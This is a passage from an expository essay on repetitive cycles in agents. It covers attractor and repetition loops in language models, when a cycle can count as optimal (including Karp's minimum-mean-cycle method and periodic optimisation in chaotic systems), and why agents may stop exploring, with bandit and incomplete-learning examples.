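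Two models in conversation can also settle into recurring patterns. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), models exchanged messages of at most 50 tokens with no instructions beyond an opening sentence, and many of the conversations became and stayed repetitive. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of a model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 topics. Each model's conversations drifted towards a style of its own, including with different random seeds and without assigned sides. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols.

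The evidence that these end regions are separate is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between one model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the first model's own messages, and treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points is the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each set, so this score can't fall below 1. Two regions of equal spread that overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight scores are below that. The repeated runs are better evidence that conversations settle, but messages can keep varying within a settled style without repeating in a fixed sequence.

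Loops in agents that have a task are a separate problem, because they occur when a program doesn't effectively limit how long it can run. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent code repositories and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects (*When Agents Do Not Stop*).

### Paraphrases that alternate

The clearest cycle of more than one step comes from repeated paraphrasing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds, showing them only the latest version each time. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier. In one example, a sentence about the US Senate's filibuster began "In this way" in round 7, "In this manner" in round 8 and "In this way" again in round 9, and most of its other words switched back as well.

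Wang and colleagues measure this with

τ = 1 − the average of d(T_i, T_{i−2}),

where T_i is the text after round i and d is the share of characters one would have to edit to turn one text into the other. An exact two-step cycle scores 1. For English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, GPT-4o 0.81 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. A text that stopped changing altogether would also score 1, so the score by itself doesn't prove alternation. But when Wang and colleagues compared every round with every other, the even-numbered versions resembled one another and so did the odd-numbered ones. The cycle is approximate, as a few words usually still differ.

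Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to self-reinforcement. The model tends to produce certain phrasings, and text with those phrasings makes similar text more likely in the next round. As evidence, they show that the model's next paraphrase becomes more predictable as the rounds go on. Each version also becomes easier to predict from the one that follows it. By the end, rewriting version A as version B is about as predictable as rewriting B as A, and a model that does both alternates between the two versions.

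The rest follows from the finite-state argument, because in each round Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, which makes each version nearly a fixed function of the last. The instruction to paraphrase discourages the model from returning the same text, so the shortest cycle available has two steps. When they also showed the model the version before the current one and required the new one to differ from both, it settled into a cycle of three. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the alternation, as we would expect from this explanation.

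The alternation survived most other attempts to break it. It persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts, when they rotated four different models, and when they raised the temperature, up to the point where the text became nonsense. Editing 5% of the text after every round had little effect when they replaced words with synonyms (τ fell from 0.77 to 0.73) and a larger effect when they swapped words around (τ fell to 0.62). They found similar cycles when models repeatedly polished, clarified or formalised a text. They also count translating back and forth between two languages as a cycle, but that task requires alternation.

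### Loops that settle, wander or change course

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) looked for cycles in two loops of this kind and found none. Both ran an 8-billion-parameter model for 50 steps at a temperature of 0.8, starting from the same sentence about music. In the first, the model kept rewriting the sentence to sound slightly more natural, and the text settled into a small range of meanings. In the second, it kept summarising the text and negating its main idea "in an abstract way", and the text wandered without settling. Neither loop showed the third type of behaviour Tacheny had defined, oscillation between separate regions.

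The two studies don't really conflict, because they measure different things. Tacheny compared meanings, so a loop that alternated between paraphrases such as "in this way" and "in this manner" would look settled by Tacheny's measure but periodic by that of Wang and colleagues. The negation loop needn't alternate between a claim and its opposite, because summarising discards information and a sentence can be negated in many abstract ways, so the second negation may not lead back to the start. The experiment shows that the instruction can determine whether a loop settles, but with only one model and one opening sentence, it can't show that oscillation is rare.

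Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested how firmly loops stay where they have settled by inserting text partway through 30-step loops with gpt-4o-mini and comparing where disturbed and undisturbed runs ended. In loops that added each output to a growing transcript, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different groups of texts 35% of the time. Inserting about 40 tokens of well-chosen text, roughly two sentences, was enough for half the runs to end in a different group from their undisturbed twins. Even 400 tokens raised the rate only about 32 percentage points above the 35% baseline.

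Whether the change lasted depended on the loop's memory. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token interruption pushed it out of its original group and left it outside at the end in about 36% of runs. When it kept everything, the figure passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. A short memory helps a loop recover because the interrupting text eventually drops out of the transcript. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, by contrast, needed a long memory to return to its old habit, because its older nodes preserved that habit.

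### A well that deepens

Repetition strengthens itself most directly when a model's input includes its own earlier repetitions. Many models fall into a *repetition loop* when they continue a text at low temperature, producing the same phrase or sentence again and again. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares such a loop to a well that deepens while something sits in it. Xu and colleagues had earlier found that the more often a sentence appears in a model's input, the more likely the model is to repeat it. The transcript thus acts much like habit strength, although the model's weights never change.

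Farid measures the depth using the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. If the repeated token's score exceeds that of the next most likely token by Δ, then at temperature T the repeated token is e^(Δ/T) times as likely as the other. The loop is easiest to leave where Δ is smallest. Farid had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 40 openings at temperature zero, and 37 of them ended in a loop, with periods of 4 to 53 tokens. The median of the smallest Δ was 0.36 in the second round of a loop, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, these values would make the repeated token about 2 times as likely as the next most likely token in the second round, 100 times in the sixth and 1,400 times in the twentieth.

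Farid proves that if the gap grew steadily without limit, a model could stay in its loop forever at any temperature. In most of the measured loops, though, the gap levelled off, so the model is certain to leave eventually, but this can take extremely long at low temperatures. GPT-2's typical loop had an even chance of lasting one more round at a temperature of 0.67 and 1,024 more rounds at 0.40. Like the habits of the two-action agent, these loops are metastable. Only the recent text cycles, because the full transcript keeps growing and never returns to an earlier state.

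Exact loops occur mainly at low temperatures. When GPT-2 wrote 200 tokens freely, 68% of its texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. Larger models in one family had deeper wells, but the largest had only a billion parameters. Farid also gave arithmetic problems to a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. It never looped exactly, but at a temperature of 0.2 it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and it reached its output limit in 13 of 18 attempts.

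Breaking a loop doesn't necessarily stop a model from repeating itself. When Farid raised the temperature as soon as a loop began, the share of GPT-2's texts that ended in a loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% were still repetitive. Extra randomness affects only the next choice, while the repeated sentences remain in the transcript and keep making similar ones more likely.

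## By what standard could a cycle be optimal?

A cycle is optimal by a given measure if no alternative does better. A goal usually provides the measure, but an agent without a final goal may have no such measure. Calling its cycle optimal then requires a measure from somewhere else, and the obvious candidates often give different results.

### Five routines and five measures

Suppose the robot's charger is in the kitchen. The battery refills whenever the robot is there, and a full charge lasts ten moves. As before, the owner awards 6 points each time the robot enters the study. The robot may also have a drive that gives it a point for entering the room it has gone longest without visiting.

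| Routine | Drive: points a minute | Survival: does the battery last? | Effort: moves a minute | Owner's points a minute | Best by preferences read off the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Kitchen and hall | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Kitchen and study | 0 | Yes | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Hall and study | 0 | No | 1 | 3, until the battery dies | Yes |
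| All three rooms in turn | 1 | Yes | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The agent's own *intrinsic drive* is the least arbitrary measure because it comes from the agent itself. It can also give a definite answer. For example, the robot that always takes its oldest exit ends up on a tour that earns the highest average reward its drive allows. But by the plain definition such a drive is a final goal, so this measure applies only to agents that have one. It also works badly for drives that fade. Once a curious agent can predict everything around it, every cycle earns zero reward, so the measure can't rank them.

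*Survival* is a pass-or-fail standard. Four of the five routines keep the battery charged forever, so all four pass equally. If each move carries a small risk of an accident, survival does rank the routines, and sitting on the charger is best. If the habit has to survive rather than the robot, every cycle that sustains itself passes.

*Effort* has a similar weakness, because the least tiring routine is to do nothing. It becomes a useful measure only when something else sets a task, such as visiting all three rooms, and we look for the least tiring way to do it. Repetition also saves the effort of deciding what to do next, but a poor routine can save as much as a good one.

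An *observer's measure* is the easiest to apply. The two shuttles through the study score highest on the owner's points while the battery lasts. A different owner, who wants someone to look into every room, would prefer the circuit. Such a judgement is fine as long as it names the observer, but it describes how well the cycle serves that person, not how well the agent is doing. The two differed in the case of Georgeon and Ritter's spinning agent.

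### Why preferences read off behaviour rank nothing

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. If we do this with the robot, we can always find preferences that its cycle satisfies perfectly, since, as Shah showed, every policy maximises some utility function. Shah's function depends on the agent's whole history, but we can also make a cycle optimal with ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. For any cycle that a fixed policy produces, we can award one point for each move in it and nothing for any other move. The cycle then earns one point a move, and no other cycle earns as much.

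A similar result holds for systems with infinitely many states. *Ergodic Optimization in Dynamical Systems* (Jenkinson, 2017) cites a theorem that every ergodic pattern of long-run behaviour, meaning one that does not split into separate patterns, is the unique best for some continuous function of the state. For a cycle, one such function is minus the distance to the nearest point of the cycle. Every cycle is therefore optimal for some function, including the robot's useless shuttle between kitchen and hall, so calling a cycle optimal in this sense gives no information about it.

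One could infer the robot's preferences in one situation and test them in another, for instance by shutting a door along its circuit. If the robot keeps pushing against the door, it does badly by a preference for visiting every room. This is a real test, but the standard is again an observer's measure, because we had to decide that the robot wanted to visit rooms rather than move its wheels in a certain pattern.

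### Why would such an agent compare at all?

An agent with no measure has no reason to compare its cycle with anything. The robot with the three-line table compares nothing. An agent that learns by repetition compares habit strengths, but these reflect how often it took each action, not how well the action turned out. It may leave its cycle after a chance slip or a push, but the cycle's poor quality won't cause it to leave.

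If such an agent's cycle is good by somebody's measure, either this is luck or something selected the agent's rule by that measure or a related one. For example, a programmer may have tested many rules and kept the one that cleaned the most floor. The agent can then follow an excellent routine without being able to tell that it is excellent.

### Beforehand or in fact, nearby or overall

Even with an agreed measure, "optimal" can mean different things. A choice is *optimal beforehand* if it is best given what the agent believed and what it would have given up by testing. It is *optimal in fact* if it is best given how the world really is.

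Suppose the robot earns 2 points a minute on its circuit and comes across a door it has never opened. Looking behind it would take ten minutes and mean forgoing 20 points. The robot estimates a one in ten chance of finding a route worth 3 points a minute. If it would have 100 minutes left after looking, the expected gain is 0.1 × 100 × 1 = 10 points, so it should keep to its circuit. If the better route does exist, the circuit is optimal given the robot's beliefs but not given the facts. With 1,000 minutes left after looking, the expected gain is 100 points, so the robot should look.

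Arora and colleagues apply a factual standard when they compare their algorithm with the fixed policy that would have earned the most from the rewards that actually occurred. Nobody could have known beforehand which policy that was. The benchmark still covers only fixed policies, and if the rewards change irregularly, an agent that changes its behaviour at the right moments can earn more than any cycle.

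A cycle can also be at least as good as every small variation on it without being the best overall. Suppose a robot gets 1 point a minute for staying in the kitchen, 5 for staying in the study, and none for moving between them. It starts in the kitchen, and its table lists "stay" for the kitchen and "go to the kitchen" for the study. Changing only the kitchen entry makes the robot shuttle between the rooms and score nothing. Changing only the study entry has no effect, because the robot never gets there. Changing both raises its score from 1 point a minute to 5. An agent that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will therefore stay in the kitchen for good.

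### Why some cycle is always among the best

When policies are judged by average reward, a cycle is always among the best policies if there are finitely many states and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state and has a fixed reward (or a fixed mean reward).

Suppose a robot moves between three places, A, B and C. Going from A to B gives a reward of 3, B to A gives 1, B to C gives 4 and C to A gives 0. There are no other moves, so the robot has a choice only at B. The loop A–B–A gives 3 + 1 = 4 over two steps, an average of 2 per step. The loop A–B–C–A gives 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 over three steps, an average of 7/3. The longer loop is better even though its last step has the lowest reward of any move, because that step returns the robot to A, where it can repeat the two moves with the highest rewards.

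Could an agent do better by mixing the loops in some clever order? If it goes round the short loop x times and the long loop y times, its average is

(4x + 7y)/(2x + 3y),

which always lies between 2 and 7/3. Taking the loops in turn, for example, gives 11/5.

The same reasoning works for any number of states. Whenever the agent's path returns to a state already on it, we can cut out the loop it has just completed. What remains at the end visits no state twice, so it has fewer steps than there are states. The loops we cut out are *simple*, meaning that they also visit no state twice before they close. Since the remainder is too short to matter in the long run, the agent's long-run average is a weighted average of the loops' averages. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no behaviour, however irregular or random, beats the best simple loop that the agent can reach.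 *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (Tranos and Proutiere, 2021) uses this kind of decomposition to prove that whenever a cycle is optimal, some simple cycle is too.

The best agent need not repeat itself exactly. A robot that follows the long loop but takes the short one on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never settles into a cycle, yet it also averages 7/3. The theorem guarantees only that this irregularity doesn't raise its long-run average.

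If actions have partly random results, some fixed policy is still among the best, but an agent that follows it may never settle into a repeated sequence. If the agent discounts later rewards, the best policy still leads to a cycle, but perhaps a different one. Suppose the robot can also stay at C for 1 point a minute. The long loop still has the best average, at 7/3 points a minute. But from C, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) to an agent with discount factor γ, and going round the loop is worth (3γ + 4γ²)/(1 − γ³). The two are equal at γ = 1/3. A robot with a smaller γ stays at C forever, because the first step away earns no points and the later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for it.

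### Karp's method

With only two loops, we can compare them by hand. With ten rooms and a door between every two, there are 1,112,073 simple loops, even if the robot must change rooms at every step. Karp (1978) found a way to identify the best loop without checking them all. Karp's method finds the loop with the lowest average cost, but *Discovering Interesting Cycles in Directed Graphs* (2019) notes that it also finds the one with the highest average reward if we reverse the signs.

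Suppose there are M states and the agent can get from each one to every other. (If it can't, one applies the method separately to each group of states that can all reach one another.) Choose any starting state. Let D_k(v) be the highest total reward on a path of exactly k steps from the start to state v, or −∞ if there is no such path. Each row of these numbers follows from the one before:

D_{k+1}(v) = the largest value of D_k(u) + r(u, v),

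where u ranges over the states with a move to v, and r(u, v) is the reward for that move. Starting from A in the example, with a dash for −∞, we get

| Steps | Best total ending at A | Best total ending at B | Best total ending at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 3 | – |
| 2 | 4 | – | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | – |

Karp's formula for the best average is

max over v of min over k of [D_M(v) − D_k(v)]/(M − k),

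where k runs from 0 to M − 1 and we ignore the dashes. For A, the choices are (7 − 0)/3 = 7/3 and (7 − 4)/1 = 3, and the smaller is 7/3. For B, the only choice is (7 − 3)/2 = 2. The larger of 7/3 and 2 is 7/3, the average of the three-step loop.

We can see why this works by subtracting the best average from every reward. This lowers the formula's value by the same amount, so we only need to show that the new value is zero. No loop now has a positive total, so cutting loops out of a path never lowers the path's total. The best total for reaching v, over paths of any length, is therefore achieved by a path with fewer than M steps. D_M(v) can't be higher than this total, so the minimum over k is never above zero.

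It remains to find a state where the minimum equals zero. We start with a best path to some state on the best loop, then extend it by repeating the loop until it has at least M steps. Each round adds nothing to the total, so the extended path is still a best path. Every initial part of it must also be a best path to the state where that part ends, since otherwise a better replacement would improve the whole path. The state reached after M steps is therefore the one we need.

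*Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (2025) recovers the loop itself by recording which state each best path came from, then tracing the path backwards from the state that gives the maximum. In the example, the best three-step path to A is A–B–C–A, which is the loop.

The number of steps in Karp's method grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of possible moves. For the ten rooms this product is 10 × 90 = 900, whereas checking every loop would mean checking more than a million. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) describes several alternatives to Karp's method, which takes equally long on easy and hard networks. *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (2023) presents a randomised algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the network, apart from logarithmic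 factors.

All these methods need a complete list of the states, moves and rewards, so an agent that has to learn the rewards by trial and error can't run them directly.

### The best behaviour is a cycle, but most cycles may be poor

An agent in a cycle is not necessarily doing well. Suppose that in the flat with ten rooms, moving from the kitchen to the study earns 1 point, moving back earns 1 point, and every other move earns nothing. Going back and forth between these two rooms earns 1 point per move, and it is the only optimal loop among the 1,112,073 simple loops. Any other simple loop can include at most one of the two moves that earn points, and needs at least three steps to do so, so it earns at most a third of a point per move.

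The theorem also applies to the worst behaviour. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the best cycle in the new problem is the worst one in the original, so some cycle is always among the worst policies too. Every fixed policy in such a world leads to a cycle, whether the policy is good or bad, so we can't tell how much reward an agent gets from the fact that it repeats itself.

### Best orbits in chaotic systems

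The argument about cutting out loops requires the agent to return to exactly the same state, which may never happen in a system with infinitely many states. Mathematicians have studied a setting where the agent chooses only its starting point. A fixed rule T then moves it from each point x to T(x), and a function f gives the reward at each point. The problem is to find the starting point whose path has the highest long-run average reward. In many chaotic systems, they have found that this highest average is still usually reached on a repeating path, or *periodic orbit*, a result they call *typical periodic optimisation*.

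A map T on a circle with positions numbered from 0 to 1 doubles each number and drops any whole part, so 1/3 goes to 2/3 and then back to 1/3. Almost every starting point leads to a path that never repeats, but there are periodic orbits of every length. If the reward is cos 2πx, the best path stays at 0, where the reward is always 1. If the reward is sin 2πx, the best path according to Jenkinson is the four-step orbit through 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. Its rewards are about 0.41, 0.74, 0.99 and −0.21, which average 0.48. The last step has a poor reward but, like the step from C to A, leads back to better ones. For almost all starting points, the average reward is 0.

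In the 1990s Brian Hunt and Edward Ott found in numerical experiments that the best orbits are usually short and periodic, and they conjectured that this holds for typical chaotic systems and smooth rewards. Contreras (2013), in *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit*, proved a version of this conjecture for *expanding* rules, which move nearby points apart by at least a fixed factor, and *Lipschitz* rewards, whose steepness is limited. For each such rule, there is an "open and dense" set of rewards with a unique best long-run pattern, which is a periodic orbit. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily small change can bring any Lipschitz reward into the set, and "open" means that a reward in the set stays there after any small enough change.

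The theorem allows exceptions. For rewards of the form cos 2π(x − θ) on the circle, there are values of θ for which the best path never repeats, though a randomly chosen θ has probability zero of being one of them. The limit on steepness is also essential. If the reward only has to be continuous, the best pattern is typically not periodic and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the space. Longer cycles can also stop being optimal after smaller changes to the reward. Jenkinson describes a result by Thierry Bousch that, for an orbit of period N, a change roughly proportional to 1/N can be enough.

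Bochi (2017), in *Ergodic optimization of Birkhoff averages and Lyapunov exponents*, speculates about why short cycles are so often optimal. In his picture, the set of possible long-run patterns is approximated by a many-sided solid whose corners are cycles. Finding the best average means finding the corner that lies furthest in a given direction. Short cycles are at the sharpest corners, and a sharp corner is furthest out for a wider range of directions than a blunt one.

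*Joint typical periodic optimization* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result by letting the rule and the reward vary together. Its hardest case is the family of rules that multiply a number x by some β above 1 and keep only the fractional part. For some values of β, periodic orbits are not typically best. With β = 2 and a reward equal to x, on an interval rather than a circle, periodic orbits can have an average reward arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches it. Values of β with this kind of failure lie arbitrarily close to every number above 1. Still, a small change to β and the reward together can always make a periodic orbit the best.

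Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Typical Periodic Optimization for Dynamical Systems*, study systems whose states are endless sequences of symbols. They prove that a cycle is typically optimal in all *sofic* systems, where a machine with finitely many states can generate the permitted sequences. They also construct the first known system where this result fails even though cycles can approximate every long-run pattern.

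An open and dense set can still have a very small probability, so these theorems do not settle whether a reward chosen at random would have a periodic optimum. In *Prevalence of the Periodicity of Maximizing Measures*, Hao, Koval and Li (2026) study Lipschitz rewards on sequences defined by a finite list of forbidden patterns. They prove that if one adds a suitable kind of random variation to any such reward, the best pattern is a periodic orbit with probability one. Part of their proof resembles the argument for finitely many states. They cut a long orbit where it nearly returns to an earlier point, then close the pieces into shorter orbits. The average rewards of these shorter orbits, weighted by length, combine to nearly the average reward of the original.

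These theorems identify the best kind of orbit, which is not the kind an agent will find. Under the sine reward, the path of a point that starts at random on the circle averages 0. The orbit that averages 0.48 is not an attractor, because the rule doubles any small distance from it at every step. An error of one part in a billion grows to the size of the whole circle in about thirty steps. An agent would have to correct its course constantly to stay on the best cycle, and it would need some reason to do so.

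## Can an agent know its cycle is the best without trying the alternatives?

An agent can know that its cycle is the best without trying the alternatives only if it already knows enough about them to rule them out. Otherwise it has to test them, which usually means giving up some reward. If the agent values the present more than the future, it may be right to skip a test, and may then spend the rest of its life in a worse cycle. If it wants the best long-run average, it usually has to keep testing forever, so it never settles completely. This assumes that the agent has a measure of reward.

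### How many alternatives there are

If every state can lead to every state, including itself, five states allow 89 simple cycles and ten allow 1,112,083. The flat with ten rooms had ten fewer because the robot could not stay put. We count the cycles of k steps among n states by listing k different states in order, which gives n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) lists, and dividing by k, because each cycle appears once for each of its k starting points. For five states, there are 5 cycles of one step, 10 of two, 20 of three, 30 of four and 24 of five. *Logarithmic numbers*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists the totals for larger n, which grow roughly as e(n − 1)!.

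The table assumes one move a minute and leaves out the time spent getting from one cycle to the next.

| States | Simple cycles | Time to go round every cycle once | Time to make every move once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 89 | 5 hours 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 1,112,083 | 19 years | 100 minutes |
| 20 | about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 13 trillion years | 400 minutes |

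The problem is therefore smaller than the number of cycles suggests. Cycles share moves, so an agent can learn about all of them by making each move once. Every state here has as many moves in as out, so a single closed tour can cover every move without repeating any. If the reward for each move never changes, a robot with ten states could finish this tour in 100 minutes, apply Karp's method to the results and know its best cycle for certain. A curious robot might try most of these moves anyway.

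If rewards vary at random, trying each move once isn't enough to identify the best cycle, and no finite number of trials gives certainty. A robot whose state includes 100 bits of memory has far too many moves to try, and a single bad move might destroy it. So whether an agent can know its cycle is the best depends partly on how much it can work out about moves it has never made.

### Ruling out a loop without trying it

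An agent that already receives the highest possible reward at every step does not need to test the alternatives. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) contains a less obvious example, in which the agent has a choice in only one state. One action leads to a five-step loop, where the average reward is 0.9 at four of the steps and 0.1 at the other. The second action leads to a three-step loop that includes the same 0.1 step. The agent knows where every action leads and that no reward exceeds 1.

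Suppose the agent has only ever gone round the five-step loop. It knows that this loop averages (4 × 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.74. It hasn't tried the other two steps of the three-step loop, but even if both give the maximum reward of 1, that loop averages only (1 + 1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.70. The agent can therefore be sure that it's right to stay in the five-step loop. Because the rewards are random, it has to estimate the 0.9s and the 0.1, but its estimates improve with every round, and after enough rounds the error is too small to close the gap of 0.04.

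The conclusion depends heavily on what the agent knows. If the shared step gave a reward of more than 0.4, the three-step loop could be better, and the agent would have to test it. The agent would also have to test that loop if it suspected the loop had four steps, since three unknown steps at the maximum reward would raise the loop's average to 3.1/4 = 0.775. Without an upper limit on rewards, the agent could never rule out that an untried step would lead to a better loop.

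Boone and Gaujal turn this into a general test. They call a world *confusing* if it matches the real one everywhere on the agent's best cycle but has a different best policy. An agent that stays in its cycle can't tell the two worlds apart. If none of the worlds the agent considers possible is confusing, it can stop testing after a finite time. If even one is, any agent that reliably learns to do well in all these worlds must leave its cycle infinitely often. An agent that knows where every action leads, as in the example, can stop testing for a sizeable share of possible rewards, but it can hardly ever stop if it has to treat almost any world as possible.

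### When a test is not worth its cost

An agent that discounts future rewards may be right not to try the alternatives at all. Suppose a known action always gives a reward of 0.5. An untried action gives either 0.9 every time, with probability p, or 0.1 every time, and a single trial is enough to find out which. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

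If the agent keeps to the known action, it gets 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it tries the other and finds that it pays 0.9, it gets 9. If it finds that it pays 0.1, it goes back to the known action and gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6. The test is therefore worthwhile if

9p + 4.6(1 − p) > 5,

which holds when p is greater than 1/11, or about 0.09.

At p = 0.05, the test is worth only 4.82, so the agent rightly declines. It learns nothing by declining, so it faces the same choice at every later step and never runs the test. If many agents are in this position and their estimate of p is accurate, one in twenty of them earns 0.5 at every step when it could earn 0.9. Each of these agents chose optimally given what it knew, but its behaviour is not in fact optimal. It will discover this only if something forces it to run the test, as a strike on the London Underground once did for commuters.

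More patient agents make this mistake less often. For a discount factor γ, the test is worthwhile when p exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999. It is never zero for an agent that discounts the future, so every such agent will decline some tests that would have turned out well.

Economists call this outcome *incomplete learning*. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) introduced it to economics with the example of a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. The title refers to slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which researchers use as a model for any choice between options with unknown rewards. The seller chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profits. Even if it follows the best possible policy, it may never learn which price is best.

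Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, found that discounting has this effect in a general model where the agent learns about an option only by choosing it. The best policy in that model always picks the option with the highest *Gittins index*. An option's index is the guaranteed reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward for ever and trying the option first. At p = 0.05, the untried action has an average reward of 0.14, but its index is about 0.38. The index is higher because the agent can learn from trying the action, but it is still too low for the agent to choose the action over a guaranteed 0.5.

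### A price that teaches nothing

Learning can also stop while the agent is still collecting results. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, consider a seller who charges each customer a price x between 0.5 and 1.5. The chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so sales at that price give no evidence about which formula is true.

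Suppose the seller thinks the second formula is twice as likely as the first. The average chance of a sale is then 1 − 0.5x, so the expected income from the next customer, x(1 − 0.5x), is highest at a price of exactly 1. A seller who considers only the next sale will charge 1, learn nothing and keep charging 1. If the first formula is true, the best price is about 0.78, and the seller permanently loses 8% of the possible income. If the second is true, the best price is about 1.33, and the loss is 6%. Harrison and colleagues show that a short-sighted seller who starts with other beliefs can drift towards such a price and stay there.

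Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that this can happen even to a seller who fully accounts for the value of future learning, as long as the seller discounts future profits. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) extends the result to agents with more than two hypotheses and explains why their beliefs can move toward a trap, a belief at which learning stops. Near the uninformative action, each result changes the agent's beliefs only slightly. If one result halves the distance to the trap and the next increases the remaining distance by half, the agent ends up at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original distance, so equal percentage changes in opposite directions bring it closer to the trap. Loertscher and McLennan prove that such traps exist if the agent is impatient enough. A very patient agent would generally avoid actions that teach it almost nothing.

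The pricing example has a simple remedy, which is to charge only prices at which the two formulas clearly differ. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who does this learns the truth exponentially fast. The seller can learn while charging the price that is best under the first formula, because it gives a 70% chance of a sale if that formula is true and 57% if the second is. Two modified versions of the short-sighted policy lose only a bounded amount in total, however many customers arrive. This works because the seller has only two hypotheses and both best prices help to tell them apart. By contrast, a robot that repeats one loop may learn nothing about another.

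### The hot-stove effect

An agent may also try an option, get a poor result by chance, and never go back to it. Researchers call this the *hot-stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one.

Suppose a familiar option always pays 0.5, while a new one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so the new option is better on average. An agent tries the new option and keeps choosing it as long as its average payoff so far is at least 0.5. The agent therefore drops it once failures outnumber successes. This happens on the first trial for 40% of agents. The chance that it ever happens is 0.4/0.6, so two-thirds of agents end up permanently with the worse option. If all agents make ten trials before they start to judge, the share is still 41%.

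The opposite mistake, overrating an option, corrects itself. If the new option gave a reward only 40% of the time, some agents would be lucky at first and overrate it. But they would keep choosing it until their average fell below 0.5, then return to the familiar option. An agent that underrates an option stops choosing it, and so stops collecting the results that would correct its estimate. As a group, agents therefore underrate the options they have dropped, even though none of their results was false.

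Li, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe a related problem they call *self-fulfilling bias*. An algorithm learns from data that its own earlier choices helped to select, and its errors influence which data it collects next. They correct the bias with instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on variation from outside the process. The corrected algorithm recovers the true values and loses little reward while learning them.

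An agent can rationally drop an option after one bad result. In an example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), the agent knows that one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until an unknown starting step, and 1 at every step from then on. The agent believes there is an even chance that the starting step will never come, and that early starts are more likely than late ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should test the second action early on, because even a single test at the first step is better than never testing. If it tests the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it will put the chance that the action ever gives a reward at 1 in 103, and no later test will be worth the reward it gives up. If the starting step is in fact 101, the agent stopped testing one step too soon and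 will get half the reward it could have had from then on.

Cohen and colleagues use this example to illustrate AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every world a computer program could generate and maximises its expected reward. Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI stops exploring in some worlds. AIXI has unlimited computing power and makes the best choice given its beliefs, yet it can settle permanently on an inferior cycle. More intelligence therefore can't guarantee that the cycle an agent expects to be best actually is.

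### Tests that never end

An agent that doesn't discount the future can't justify skipping a test in this way, because a small improvement that lasts forever outweighs any finite loss of reward. Researchers measure how well such an agent learns by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it has earned so far than the best policy would have earned. If the regret after T steps grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible average.

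Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that regret usually can't stop growing. Their result covers agents whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T whatever the options turn out to pay. Suppose the best option pays 1 with probability b and otherwise nothing, and a worse one does so with probability a. In the long run, the agent must try the worse option at least about (ln T)/K times, where

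K = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

K measures how easy it is to tell the two probabilities apart. For a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, K is about 0.02, so the agent needs about 690 tests in its first million steps and about 1,030 in its first billion. It loses an average of 0.1 points per test, or about 69 points in a million steps and 103 in a billion.

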